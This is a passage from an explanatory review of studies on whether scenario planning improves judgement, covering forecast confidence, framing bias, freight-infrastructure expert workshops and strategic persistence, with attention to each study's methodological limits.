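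Kuhn and Sniezek found the opposite in 1996. Psychology students made forecasts fifty years ahead, such as the size of the world's population, and those who read scenarios became more confident than a control group. Schoemaker's experiment used different tasks and a different design, and its students knew more about their subject.

Meissner and Wulf (2013), in *Cognitive benefits of scenario planning*, studied a different mistake, the framing bias. People often choose differently when the same facts are described as a gain or as a loss. Among 252 graduate management students, scenario planning reduced this bias and improved the quality of decisions more than traditional planning tools did. However, the students rated their own decisions, and people who have just finished a demanding exercise may overrate its benefits.

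The most realistic evidence comes from transport. *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions* (Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues, 2014) describes three workshops the researchers ran for American agencies that were planning freight routes, ports and other infrastructure for the next 30 years. Company executives, government planners and other specialists judged possible investments before each workshop. In the first two workshops, they judged the investments again after working through one scenario, and once more after seeing how the investments fared in all the scenarios.

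More than half of the judgements changed, though experts who had been certain at the start changed their minds much less often. Average confidence stayed the same. At a seaport, for example, it was 81% both before and after. Working through a single scenario tended to push experts towards investments that suited it. When they changed their minds about an investment that was useful in their scenario, 63% of the changes were in its favour, compared with 47% of changes overall. A finance minister who reads only one vivid story about AI may be influenced in the same way, which is a good reason to present several scenarios together.

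In the third workshop, 27 experts chose between strategies that ranged from committing to specific projects to setting aside money for later decisions. They chose the least flexible strategy in 65% of cases before the exercise and 50% afterwards, and support for the more flexible strategies grew.

That result is encouraging for those who want governments to keep their options open, but it is not strong evidence. Phadnis and colleagues had no control group and told participants in the questionnaire how flexible each strategy was, so some may have guessed what the researchers hoped to find. The 351 pairs of answers came from only 27 people, so the result is less certain than the number of answers suggests. Participants also used the scenarios only once and were not accountable for their recommendations.

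A flexible choice isn't necessarily a better one, either. *Overcoming strategic persistence* comes closer to measuring performance, using a laboratory game in which players had to abandon a strategy that had stopped working. Scenario analysis helped them switch, although the effect depended on how well they had been doing before. One study of real companies found that those using scenario planning grew faster and made higher profits, but this may be because successful companies have more time and money for such exercises.
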